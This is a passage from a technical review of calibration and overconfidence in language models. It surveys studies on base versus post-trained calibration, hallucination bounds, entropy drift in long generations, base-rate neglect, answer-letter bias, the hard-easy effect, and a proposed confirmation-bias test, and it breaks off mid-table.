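- They assume that pretraining makes every helpful correction that a model could easily learn. A 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues supports a related claim. If small networks can represent a set of corrections, then the lowest-loss network of a slightly larger size is locally loss-optimal for them. Real training adjusts a network step by step and may never find the lowest-loss one.
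- They assume that a model can easily learn these corrections if it can predict its own answers. What they prove is that such a model could represent the corrections with a small circuit added on top. A network may be able to represent something that training never finds.
- They assume that models behave as if they had trained on the test questions, even though any one set of questions resembles only a small part of the pretraining text.

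### Testing the theory

Because the proof has these gaps, the case rests largely on experiments. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly at competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA.

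Five worked examples in each prompt led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, with a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer). The study computed sampled confidence from 50 answers per question and counted the model as right if its most frequent answer matched the reference answer. It measured miscalibration with a smoothed version of ECE that averages over nearby confidence levels instead of using bins.

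The theory implies that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, and nearly all of them were. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did about as well as large ones, and more accurate models weren't better calibrated. Calibration was about the same for full sentences as for short answers, as we would expect if it depends on meaning and not on wording. The results for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how large the contrasts can be. The columns for direct answers give the lower and higher error of the two answer styles, short answers and full sentences.

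| Qwen3 model | Base, direct answers | Base, chain of thought | Post-trained, direct answers | Post-trained, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.017, 0.018 | 0.230 | 0.490, 0.941 | 0.099 |
| 8B | 0.017, 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.507, 0.947 | 0.126 |
| 14B | 0.024, 0.030 | 0.202 | 0.504, 0.951 | 0.154 |

The errors near 0.95 look suspicious. An overconfident model can only have an error that large if nearly all its answers are wrong and nearly all its samples agree. That would be strange for models that can solve many such problems when they reason first. The program that extracted the answers may have picked up some fixed opening text instead, though nobody seems to have checked. These values are therefore poor evidence of how overconfident the models are.

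The theory gives no reason to expect calibration from models trained on anything other than log loss, and many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The most informative comparison is between the base version of Mistral 7B, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour responses that raters preferred over ones they rejected. The first two versions, both trained on log loss, were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

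This comparison suggests that preference training is more harmful than instruction data itself, but it covers only one family of models. Nakkiran and colleagues blamed instruction tuning with reinforcement learning in their original abstract, but they refer to instruction tuning in general in the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version. The broader wording fits Huang and colleagues' finding that training on example responses usually raised ECE on exam questions. That finding doesn't contradict the theory, because log loss on example responses trains a model to match those responses, which may look nothing like an exam.

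Chain of thought should also break calibration, because a model that needs to reason to reach an answer can't predict that answer beforehand. On mathematics, base models did become miscalibrated when they reasoned first, but they became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most frequent of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. If 30 samples agree and the other 20 scatter, the confidence is only 60%. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

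Whether this counts as miscalibration depends on which answer the probability is for. In the example, 60% is too low for the answer that wins the vote. But someone who runs the model once gets a single sampled solution, which has a 60% chance of being correct, so for them 60% is exactly right.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained a small set of extra weights on base Qwen2.5 models of five sizes so that each model would predict the distribution of its own answers directly from a GSM8K question. They did this for three styles of answer, which gave 15 cases. Models that could predict their own answers well were also well calibrated. The cases with poor predictions and high calibration error were the ones with chain of thought and the one where the smallest model answered in full sentences.

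This test usefully predicts calibration without using the right answers. But the correlation comes mostly from the difference between reasoning and answering directly, so anything else that changes when a model reasons could also produce it. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are better evidence for the mechanism because that model didn't reason first, though they are only one case out of 15.

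The theory doesn't predict calibration when confidence comes from the tokens of a single wording, so the high ECE of base models in some of the earlier tests doesn't contradict the theory.

### Matching text is different from matching the truth

The theory concerns how often a model's answer matches the answer in a body of text. In the experiments the reference answers were correct, so matching them meant being right. In other cases, an answer can match the text and still be wrong. If 70% of the texts containing a certain sentence complete it with a popular misconception, log loss rewards a model for giving that misconception a probability of 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but say they would expect different results on it.

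New tasks raise a similar problem. A model can be calibrated on both trivia and mathematics, even if each needs a different correction, as long as it can tell which kind of question it is facing. Pretraining pushes the model to learn both corrections because both kinds of question resemble its training text. It provides no such pressure for a task that resembles nothing in that text, or for a familiar task in an unfamiliar format.

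The argument also covers only the model's confidence in its top answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers at once would require a far larger set of corrections. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect a model to learn them all in pretraining, because there is too little data when there are many possible answers. A base model's top answer could therefore be correct as often as its probability implies, while the probabilities it gives the alternatives are badly wrong.

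### Why a calibrated model still makes errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a base model that fits its training text well must produce some false statements, even if every statement in that text is true. The paper treats writing as a harder version of deciding whether a given statement is valid.

Take a set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones $V$ and errors $E$. Half the time, draw a statement from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones. The other half, draw one at random from the errors. Now use the language model as a classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If this classifier is wrong at a rate $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$, the share of errors in the text that the model generates satisfies

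$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the model's own text and real text in the share of statements to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold.

Each error that the classifier accepts has a probability above the threshold of $1/|E|$, so the model will sometimes write it. Valid statements that the classifier rejects make up some share of real text, and a calibrated model must give the same share of its own probability to statements below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's total probability, so the rest of that share goes to errors.

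Kalai and colleagues justify a small $\delta$ with a version of the slope argument above. They multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor, rescale, and look at how the loss changes with that factor. The size of the slope is exactly $\delta$, so a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss with a simple correction. A small $\delta$ is a weaker condition than a low ECE because it applies at only one threshold.

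Birthdays are a practical example of the bound. No pattern lets a model work out someone's birthday, so it has to guess any date it didn't see in training. According to an old result of Alan Turing's, the share of observations that appear exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

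The exact theorem subtracts terms to allow for chance. With 364 wrong dates for each person and 100 million training examples, a perfectly calibrated model would have an error rate of at least 18%, with 99% probability. With 10,000 examples, the terms add up to more than 90%, so the bound falls below zero and doesn't rule out any error rate. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method that produces a calibrated model with an error rate close to 20%, so the bound can't be made much stronger.

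None of these errors requires overconfidence. If a model has no information about a birthday, it can give each date a probability of 1 in 365, which is calibrated. But when it writes "4 January", the sentence looks as certain as one about a birthday it has seen a thousand times. The uncertainty shows only in the probabilities or in repeated samples. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. DeepSeek-V3 is a post-trained model, and the prompt told it to answer only if it knew, but the disagreement illustrates how low confidence appears in repeated samples.

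A model can also make calibrated errors because it is too simple. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability in both cases, and likewise "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, its error rate is at least 50%, but it is perfectly calibrated if it gives each ending a probability of 50%.

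A model that makes no errors is easy to build, but it won't be calibrated. One that always answers "I don't know" gives that phrase a probability far above its frequency in real text. One that only repeats birthdays from its training text also makes no errors. But in the example, it would put all its probability on statements that make up about 80% of new text, so its $\delta$ would be about 0.2 and the bound on its error rate would drop to zero.

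This is why Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models. Further training can teach a model to say "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text, though the model then fits that text less well. They attribute much of the guessing that remains after post-training to exam-style grading, which gives no credit for admitting uncertainty.

### Entropy in long texts

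A short answer gives a model little time to go wrong. For longer texts, Mark Braverman and colleagues proposed a different test in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2020). A model $p$ is *entropy calibrated* if its average log loss on text that it generates equals its average log loss on human text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{Y} \sim p}\,[-\log p(\hat{Y})] = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\,[-\log p(Y)],$$

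where $p^*$ is the distribution of human text. The left side is the model's entropy, which is the loss it would have if its own probabilities were exactly right. The right side is the loss it really has. If entropy is higher than log loss, the model is too uncertain, and its text tends to become incoherent. If entropy is lower, the model is too certain, and its text tends to become repetitive.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured log loss and entropy for 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while entropy per token on the models'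 own text kept rising above it. This means the base models were too uncertain, and became more so as they generated more text.

Larger models were hardly better on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law relating model size to the gap between entropy and log loss, and found an exponent of about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. Making a model ten times as large therefore shrinks the gap by about 11% on prose and about half on code.

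Their rough prediction for these exponents comes from a simplified model of text generation, in which a program draws tokens from those it saw in training. Its output goes wrong after it produces a token that it saw only once, because it has too little data on what should follow. The birthday argument also uses the count of tokens seen only once. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such a token after $m$ training tokens shrinks as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, more training data barely helps, because it keeps adding new rare tokens.

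| Text | Measured $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The prediction matches the difference between prose and code, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three kinds of text are too few to confirm it. The formula strictly requires $\alpha$ above 1, so the value for Wikipedia is an extrapolation. The newer models also improved faster with size than the older ones, possibly because their developers finished pretraining on cleaner, less varied text. Most of these developers haven't published the details.

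Users see less of this problem because they rarely sample from an unadjusted base model. One common adjustment is lowering the temperature, which makes the most probable tokens even more probable. Cao and colleagues found that this lowered entropy but raised log loss on human text. Instruction tuning had the same two effects. In the largest tuned models, entropy fell below log loss, so these models were too certain. But the effect of size on tuned models varied between model families, so it is unclear whether larger models are generally more prone to overconfidence.

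The entropy results also challenge the idea that pretraining makes every easy improvement. One simple change would be to raise the probability of every complete text to a power slightly above 1, then rescale over all possible texts. At a power of 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to the power equals the log loss minus the model's entropy. The base models' entropy was higher than their log loss, so this change would lower their loss.

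This correction may be too hard to learn. Rescaling over all possible texts is infeasible. To approximate it token by token, a model would have to estimate how uncertain the rest of the text will be after each candidate token, and avoid tokens that lead to high uncertainty. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind can calibrate entropy without raising log loss, if some learning method can accurately predict the future uncertainty. The procedure is far too slow to use because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

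They also suggest that predicting this uncertainty is "not particularly complex" for a neural network, though they haven't tested it. If they are right, Nakkiran and colleagues' assumption is doubtful, because pretraining should already have made the correction. If the uncertainty is hard to predict, the two sets of results are compatible. Base models can predict short answers in advance but not long texts, which would explain why they are calibrated on the first and miscalibrated on the second.

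### When a model reads its own output

Entropy rises as a generated text gets longer because errors build up. In pretraining, the model predicts each token from text in the training data, but when it generates text, it predicts from tokens it drew itself, some of them slightly wrong. Braverman and colleagues showed that if a model's distribution differs from that of human text by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\varepsilon$ (the extra log loss from using the wrong distribution), entropy at step $t$ can differ from log loss by at most $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.11 at the first token and about 1 at the hundredth, so a model that is very accurate one token at a time can still drift a long way.

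Posters on online AI forums have described the same shift in terms of evidence. A statement in the training text is evidence about the world, because a person wrote it and may have known something. Log loss rewards the model for using this evidence. A statement the model has just generated gives it no new evidence about the world, since the statement came from the model's own probabilities. But standard pretraining doesn't teach the model to treat its own statements differently, because it never has to continue text it is generating itself.

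The birthday example shows how this could turn a calibrated guess into an overconfident belief. The model begins with a probability of 1 in 365 for each date and happens to write "4 January". Suppose that when a text in the training data gives a birthday and mentions it again later, the two dates agree 95% of the time and are also correct 95% of the time. The model then learns to give the first date a probability of 95% when the birthday comes up again. That probability is well calibrated for text written by people, but when the first date was the model's own guess, it is right only once in 365 times.

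Cao and colleagues confirm that models become miscalibrated when they continue their own text, but the error they found is in the opposite direction, towards too much uncertainty. Both effects could occur together. A strange token may make the rest of a text harder to predict, while a definite claim makes the model more certain when the same claim comes up again. An average over all tokens can't separate the two effects. A direct test would compare a model's confidence in a claim with how often the claim is true, both after people have stated it and after the model has.

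## Where model probabilities depart from base rates

Training on text rewards a model for matching how often each continuation appears in text, but answering a question often requires a different base rate. The prompt may supply that rate, as when a problem gives the number of marbles of each color. It may also be how often something happens in the world, which can differ from how often people write about it, or the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Models also have their own base rates for answer letters on multiple-choice tests, favoring some letters regardless of the question. Model probabilities depart from the correct rates in different ways, and only some of these errors are overconfidence.

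### Rates given in the prompt

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested whether models follow a rate given in the prompt. In one example, a boy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the text stops just before the color of the marble he grabs. Red should get a probability just over 50%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

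The study covered eight open models, each in a base and a post-trained version, and four post-trained OpenAI models. For each color, the researchers added up the probabilities of common spellings such as "red" and "Red". They instructed the post-trained models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text.

On 165,000 problems about two colors, the OpenAI models put nearly all their probability on those colors but divided it badly between them. Their error scores correspond to an average error of 21 to 30 percentage points in the probability of either color. Simpler rules would have smaller errors, 11 points for always giving the more numerous color 70% and about 17 for giving each color 50%.

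The models didn't always favor the more numerous color. Given 51 purple marbles and then 98 white ones, GPT-4o-mini assigned purple a probability of 99.8%, when it should have been 34%. In one set of tests, it favored purple for all 100 pairs of numbers when purple came first, but tended to favor the more numerous color when white came first. Other models had different biases. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, for example, leaned towards the second option.

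The results for base models are harder to interpret because a base model may continue the sentence without naming a color. On average, the eight base models gave the two colors only 30% to 54% of their probability, and the rest went to other continuations. The error score counts this missing probability as error. The base Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.55, but it would have scored at least 0.44 even if it had perfectly split the probability it gave to the two colors.

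Lovering and colleagues also rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100% and measured how spread out they were. The post-trained models were too concentrated on one color, while the base models were only 0.02 to 0.13 bits too spread out. But a model that ignored the numbers and always split the probability evenly would be only about 0.14 bits too spread out, so this result doesn't show that the base models used the numbers.

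A better test for base models was to request a whole number drawn at random from a short interval, such as 2 to 4. The base models put 82% to 96% of their probability on valid numbers. They gave their most probable number 28% on average, compared with 23% under an even spread. The post-trained versions gave theirs 66%. The most probable number was the same before and after post-training in 48% of the problems, so post-training often seems to enlarge a mild preference that the base model already has. The instruction in the prompt may also have contributed to the increase, since only the post-trained models received it.

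The base models' errors on the color problems were larger when one of the two numbers was much more common in text than the other, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.71. In the OpenAI models, the correlation was negative. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to how often the numbers appear in training data, but the size of the numbers could explain both results. Small numbers are more common in text, so two numbers with very different frequencies tend to be far apart in value. Such pairs produce the largest errors in a model that splits its probability almost evenly and the smallest errors in a model that puts all of it on the larger number.

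GPT-4o's answer didn't follow the prompt, which asked for probabilities that match the numbers, but it may not show that the model was wrong about the contents of the bag. The 99.7% is the probability that it writes "red", and a model that always names the likelier color would write "red" every time. This explanation doesn't cover cases where a model favored the less numerous color.

### Preferences among answer letters

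A multiple-choice test adds a base rate unrelated to the subject of the question. In *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured how much Llama 3.1 8B favors each answer letter when there is nothing to answer. They replaced the question with the word "QUESTION" and all four options with the word "CHOICE", then averaged each letter's probability over every order of the letters. A had the highest average probability, followed by D, B and C. The paper doesn't specify whether the model was the base or the post-trained version.

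They then ran the model on MMLU. For each letter, they asked the model whether it believed that choice was the most correct, and they counted the letter with the highest probability of "Yes" as its answer. The model chose C far more often than any other letter and D least often, although the right answers are spread almost evenly over the four. When the model wrote up to 100 tokens of reasoning before answering, it chose C nearly every time and never chose D.

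Within each subject, Moore and colleagues correlated the four letter priors with how often the model chose each letter, then combined the results. The correlation was negative, so the model chose a letter *less* often if it had favored that letter in the empty test. They have no explanation for this. The priors accounted for 68% of the variation in the model's choices without reasoning and 93% with it. Moore and colleagues compare the increase to confirmation bias, which the next section examines.

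There are three reasons to doubt the link between priors and choices:

- Each correlation rests on four letters, and the priors are the same four numbers in every subject. If the model's preferences are also similar across subjects, the study has little more evidence than a single set of four points. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would reach 68% about 18% of the time, and 93% about 4% of the time.
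- When the researchers measured the priors with the same yes-or-no question that they used for the choices, the link almost disappeared. The priors then accounted for 11% of the variation without reasoning and less than 1% with it.
- The model answered only 38% of the questions correctly, and 36% with reasoning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got over 60% from both versions by reading the letter probabilities directly, so the roundabout method probably hid much of what the model knows.

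The model's choices are clearly uneven, at least with this method, but how uneven they are depends on how the model reasons. A prompt called APriCoT, which makes the model reason about each option separately, spread its choices almost evenly and raised accuracy to 43%.

### Rates in the world and rates in text

A base model learns how often people write about things, which can differ greatly from how often they happen. Suppose outcome $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of all cases, and each case of it leads to $m_i$ mentions in text on average. Its share of the mentions is then

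$$\frac{q_i\,m_i}{\sum_j q_j\,m_j}.$$

If an accident happens on one trip in 1,000 and gets 100 times as many mentions as an ordinary trip, trips with accidents account for about 9% of all mentions of trips. A base model that matched the text perfectly would give an accident a probability of about 9% in a story about a trip. This gap between text and world is called reporting bias.

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, describe several ways in which training text can distort frequencies. One is repetition. They cite an estimate that only 33% of online news articles are original. A second version of the same report adds little evidence, but it doubles the number of times the claim appears in the training text. Another is selective silence. On a programming forum, people who know the answer to a question tend to post it, but people who don't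 know rarely say so, and the text therefore understates how often people have no answer.

They propose a theory of where such errors come from, and they take their evidence about language models from other studies. In one of their examples, models linked "he" with high-status jobs such as doctor three to six times as often as "she", a wider gap than in actual employment. This is consistent with reporting bias, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from repetition rather than other causes. A direct test would compare a model's probability for an outcome with how often that outcome appears in its training text and how often it happens in the world.

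Reporting bias also doesn't have to carry over into every answer. Training text contains accident statistics as well as accident stories, and a model may use the statistics when someone asks for a rate. *OpenEstimate*, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well this works by having post-trained models give probability distributions for real-world quantities. The distributions were often overconfident, meaning too narrow, and carried only about as much information as five random samples from the population in question. If the true rate is 20%, an estimate from five random cases has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

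### Combining a base rate with other evidence

Even a model that has the right base rate must combine it with the details of the case. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested post-trained models on this with problems similar to those psychologists have long given people. When a problem supplied every number required for Bayes' theorem, the best models did better than people. They did much worse when they had to judge part of the evidence for themselves.

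In the main test, psychologists have written descriptions of 100 professors. Either 75 are computer scientists and 25 work in the humanities, or the reverse. The model reads one description, chosen at random, of a man named Jason, and gives the probability that he is a computer scientist. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{CS} \mid \text{description})}{P(\text{hum.} \mid \text{description})} = \frac{P(\text{CS})}{P(\text{hum.})} \times \frac{P(\text{description} \mid \text{CS})}{P(\text{description} \mid \text{hum.})}.$$

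The last factor measures how strongly the description points to computer science. Nobody knows its value, but it doesn't depend on how many computer scientists are in the group. The odds before reading the description are 3 in one version and 1/3 in the other, so the final odds should differ by a factor of 9, whatever the description is. The table gives the ratio between the two final odds for each model.

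| Model | Neutral description | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanities professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.86 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.36 | 2.58 | 1.28 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 1.62 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 1.52 | 1.6 |

Most of the models used the base rate correctly when the description was neutral but almost ignored it when the description fit a stereotype. People also underuse the base rate, but to about the same degree for all three kinds of description. In older studies with 70 and 30 professionals, their answers differed by a factor of about 2, when the correct factor was 5.44.

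Base-rate neglect makes some probabilities too extreme, which can look like overconfidence, but it makes others not extreme enough. Given a description typical of a computer scientist, GPT-4o put the probability that the person was one at 78% when computer scientists were in the majority and 74% when they were in the minority. If 74% is right, the majority answer should have been 96%, and if 78% is right, the minority answer should have been 28%. If the truth lies in between and the description is three times as likely for a computer scientist as for someone in the other group, the right answers are 90% and 50%. GPT-4o's probability would then be too low (underconfident) in the first case and too high (overconfident) in the second.

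The models could apply Bayes' theorem. Changing a single word of the request, such as "indicate" to "compute", made them work through the calculation and correct the bias. The bias was harder to fix when the models had to remember the base rates. In another test, Li and Rui described a graduate student, Adam, who resembled a student in a small field, agricultural and veterinary science. The probabilities the models gave for Adam being in each of three fields closely followed their ratings of how similar he was to a student in that field, and were higher for smaller fields. GPT-4o put the small field's share of students at 2% to 4% when asked separately, but used figures between 10% and 30% when working out the probability that Adam was in it.

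Li and Rui suspect that preference training causes base-rate neglect because it compares one preferred response with one rejected response, which doesn't show how common each kind is. They did not test any base models, so this remains a conjecture.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested models that had only been through pretraining. They compared the change in a model's probabilities after it read some evidence with the change that Bayes' theorem requires. Across five model families, larger and more capable models followed the theorem more consistently. But a model can update correctly from an inaccurate starting probability. A model that took the 9% from the accident example as the rate for real trips could follow Bayes' theorem exactly and still overestimate the risk after every piece of evidence.

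### The model's own success rate

When a model states its confidence in an answer, the relevant base rate is how often it gets such questions right. Michael and colleagues designed a test, LifeEval, to see whether confidence follows this rate. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and guesses the age at death. It also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers can vary the difficulty precisely without changing anything else about the question.

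On guesses within one year, the 11 post-trained models were overconfident by about 25 points. On guesses within 20 years, they were underconfident, stating 80.5% confidence on average when the true probability was 92.0%. This is the hard-easy effect, in which people or models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the chance of being right rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

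A model can show this pattern without being overconfident overall. Suppose it gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, can't tell them apart, and states 70% confidence every time. On a test with equal numbers of both, its average confidence matches its accuracy, but it is 20 points overconfident on the hard questions and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones.

More generally, let $a$ be the accuracy on a group of questions, and suppose average confidence changes by only $k$ points for each point of accuracy, with $k$ below 1. If confidence and accuracy agree at some level $a^*$, then

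$$\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy} = (1-k)(a^* - a).$$

The difference is positive for questions harder than $a^*$ and negative for easier ones. The two LifeEval averages give a $k$ of about 0.56 and an $a^*$ of about 66%. On these figures, models would look overconfident to a researcher who used only hard questions and underconfident to one who used only easy questions.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*) offer one account of how such compression could arise. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 for the probabilities of future events, such as rain on a random day in England, and of combinations of those events. For any two events, $P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$ should be zero. The models' answers deviated from such rules in the same way people's do.

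A model of human judgment, the Bayesian Sampler, predicts these deviations. It assumes that a person imagines $N$ cases and combines the result with a prior centered on 50%. If the strength of the prior is $\beta$ and the underlying probability is $\theta$, the average judgment is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, this is $0.8\,\theta + 0.1$, so 2% becomes about 12% and 98% becomes about 88%. Every judgment includes the constant 0.1, so the sum above, which adds two judgments and subtracts one, comes to 0.1 instead of zero. If the same happens when a model judges its own answers, confidence will vary less than accuracy. Zhu and Griffiths didn't test this. Another theory, in which random noise distorts each judgment, predicts the same deviations.

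Some models show little compression, though. For each model, Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 1 means confidence stays the same as questions get harder, and a slope of 0 means it falls as much as accuracy does. The average was 0.17 for the five models the study classes as reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. In LifeEval, the difficulty is visible in the question itself, so a high slope means the model failed to use information it had.

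Compression also doesn't explain why average confidence is so high on some tests. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five post-trained models 10,000 yes-or-no questions that require combining facts from Wikidata, a public database. They generated the questions automatically so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

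| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 points |

Across the models, accuracy ranged over 38 points and confidence over only 9. Confidence also varied less than accuracy within most of the models. When GPT-4o's confidence dropped by 10 points, its accuracy dropped by about 26. But o1's stated confidence was 95% at an accuracy of 73%, where the LifeEval averages would imply a confidence of about 70%. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy only near the top of the scale is overconfident on almost any test, and the arithmetic of the hard-easy effect doesn't explain why the two match only at such high accuracy. GPT-3.5 is a special case because its accuracy was below the 50% that guessing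 would give, so something about the questions must have misled it systematically.

People who answered some of the same questions were right 66% of the time and stated 70% confidence. When they stated 100% confidence, they were about as accurate as the models, at 81% compared with 80% for GPT-4o. But unlike the models, people often admitted to guessing, giving about 50% confidence for more than a third of their answers.

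Sun and colleagues explain the models' overconfidence as a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which those who know least are least able to recognize how little they know. Their results fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with the explanation that the models use only the top of the confidence scale.

Neither study included base models, and the theory in the previous section doesn't rule out a hard-easy effect in them. A calibrated model's confidence doesn't have to match its accuracy at each level of difficulty. The model whose confidence is 70% on every question is perfectly calibrated, even though that is 20 points too high for the hard questions and 20 points too low for the easy ones.

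### Which errors count as overconfidence

GPT-4o's 99.7% for red is overconfident in the sense that it is too far from the base rate. The numbers slightly favor red, but the model gave red a much higher probability than they justify. GPT-4o-mini's 99.8% for purple is a different kind of error, because the numbers favor white. The model followed the order and names of the colors instead, so giving purple 60% would have been the same kind of error, though a smaller one.

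A preference for one answer letter is also a bias, not overconfidence. A model that answered C to every question with 25% confidence would be well calibrated on a balanced four-option test, but its answers would be useless. A model can show reporting bias even when it matches its training text exactly, as the model that gives an accident 9% does, because the text doesn't reflect how often events actually happen. Base-rate neglect pushes some probabilities too far from the base rate and leaves others too close to it, so a researcher who tests only one version of the Jason problem could find either error, depending on the version.

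A model is overconfident in its own answers when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, and Sun and colleagues found this in all five of their models. In the hard-easy effect, a model's confidence changes too little with difficulty, which can happen even when its average confidence matches its accuracy.

All the clear cases of overconfidence here come from post-trained models. The base models in Lovering and colleagues' interval test came close to an even spread. The other results for base models are too indirect to show whether those models are overconfident.

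## Confirmation bias as a proposed cause

Confirmation bias means seeking or weighing evidence so as to favor what one already believes. It could make a language model overconfident if the model settles on a first answer, gives too much weight to whatever supports it, and becomes more confident without gaining any information that justifies the increase. Moore and colleagues suspected this when reasoning made a model's choice of answer letters more lopsided, but their experiment couldn't test it. More recent studies come closer to testing it, and they find that models stick to their first answers in some settings and give them up far too easily in others.

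### What the hypothesis claims

By Bayes' theorem, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. We can describe a biased reasoner by raising that ratio to a power $w$:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{w}.$$

An unbiased reasoner gives all evidence a weight of $w = 1$. Under confirmation bias, $w$ is larger for evidence that favors the first answer than for evidence against it. Suppose a model starts 60% sure of its first answer, then reads one argument that should double the odds and another that should halve them. With $w = 1$ for both, it ends at 60%. If it lowers $w$ to 0.5 for the opposing argument only, it ends at 68%. Five such pairs take it to 89%, even though the evidence is balanced.

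Overconfidence alone is therefore not a sign of confirmation bias, since a model may be too sure from the start or may overreact to all evidence alike. To count as confirmation bias, the bias has to favor whichever answer the model gave first.

A language model could acquire such a bias by imitating people, who often state a conclusion and then argue only for it. A base model that predicts such writing well will follow a stated opinion with arguments for it. The bias could also come from conditioning on an answer the model has already written, as in the birthday example, where it treats its own guess as if someone who knew the answer had written it. Or post-training could add the bias, for instance if raters prefer responses that defend one position to the end. Of these three causes, only post-training should leave base models unaffected.

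### The Martingale Score

A rational believer doesn't expect her belief to rise or fall on average, a condition called the martingale property. Suppose she gives a claim a 60% probability and is about to see the result of a test that comes out positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. She has a 60% chance of seeing a positive result, which would raise her belief to 80%, and a 40% chance of seeing a negative result, which would lower it to 30%. Her expected future belief is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, or 60%, the same as her present belief.

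He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. They record a model's belief $b_{\text{prior}}$ before it reasons and its belief afterwards, and fit a line to the changes $\Delta b$ over many questions:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon.$$

The Martingale Score is the slope $\beta_1$. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Here are two imaginary models that start with the same beliefs about four questions.

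| First belief | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final belief, model C | 10% | 35% | 65% | 90% | 0.35 |
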